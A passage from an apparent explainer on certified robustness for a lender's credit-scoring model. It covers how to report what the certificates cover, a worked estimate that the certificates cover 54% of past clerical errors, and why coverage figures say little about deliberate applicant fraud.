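| Who may change what | Clerks may mistype any field; applicants may misstate housing; tax records confirm income and a credit bureau confirms debts |
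| Results | Exact proofs; share of rows certified at several radii, with the number and dates of the test rows |
| Realistic changes covered | An estimate for accidental errors and a list of uncovered deliberate changes |

The entries have to agree with one another. The lender says that applicants may misstate their housing but that the proof doesn't cover changes to that answer, so a reader can see the gap without understanding norms. Readers learn from the entry on constraints that some failed proofs may be false alarms, and that they should recalculate the debt ratio before deciding whether the certificate covers a change in income.

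The lender can use its own records to estimate what share of accidental errors the certificates cover. Suppose staff have corrected 1,000 errors in past applications. In 620 cases the incorrect row was within 0.05 of the corrected one, and in 540 of those the corrected row has a certificate at that radius, so the certificates cover 54% of the errors. Another 80 errors were small enough but affected rows without a certificate, and 380, such as wrong housing answers, were outside the ball. The model may still have made the same decision in many of these 460 cases, which the lender can check by running it on both versions of each row. The estimate leaves out errors that staff never noticed.

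A coverage percentage is much less useful for deliberate changes, because an applicant can choose a change that the proof doesn't cover. Even if the certificates covered 99% of the false statements in past applications, B would need only one from the remaining 1%. For fraud, the lender should list the uncovered changes that applicants could make, with the estimated price of each. In B's case, the first entry would be a false claim to own a home, at $300.
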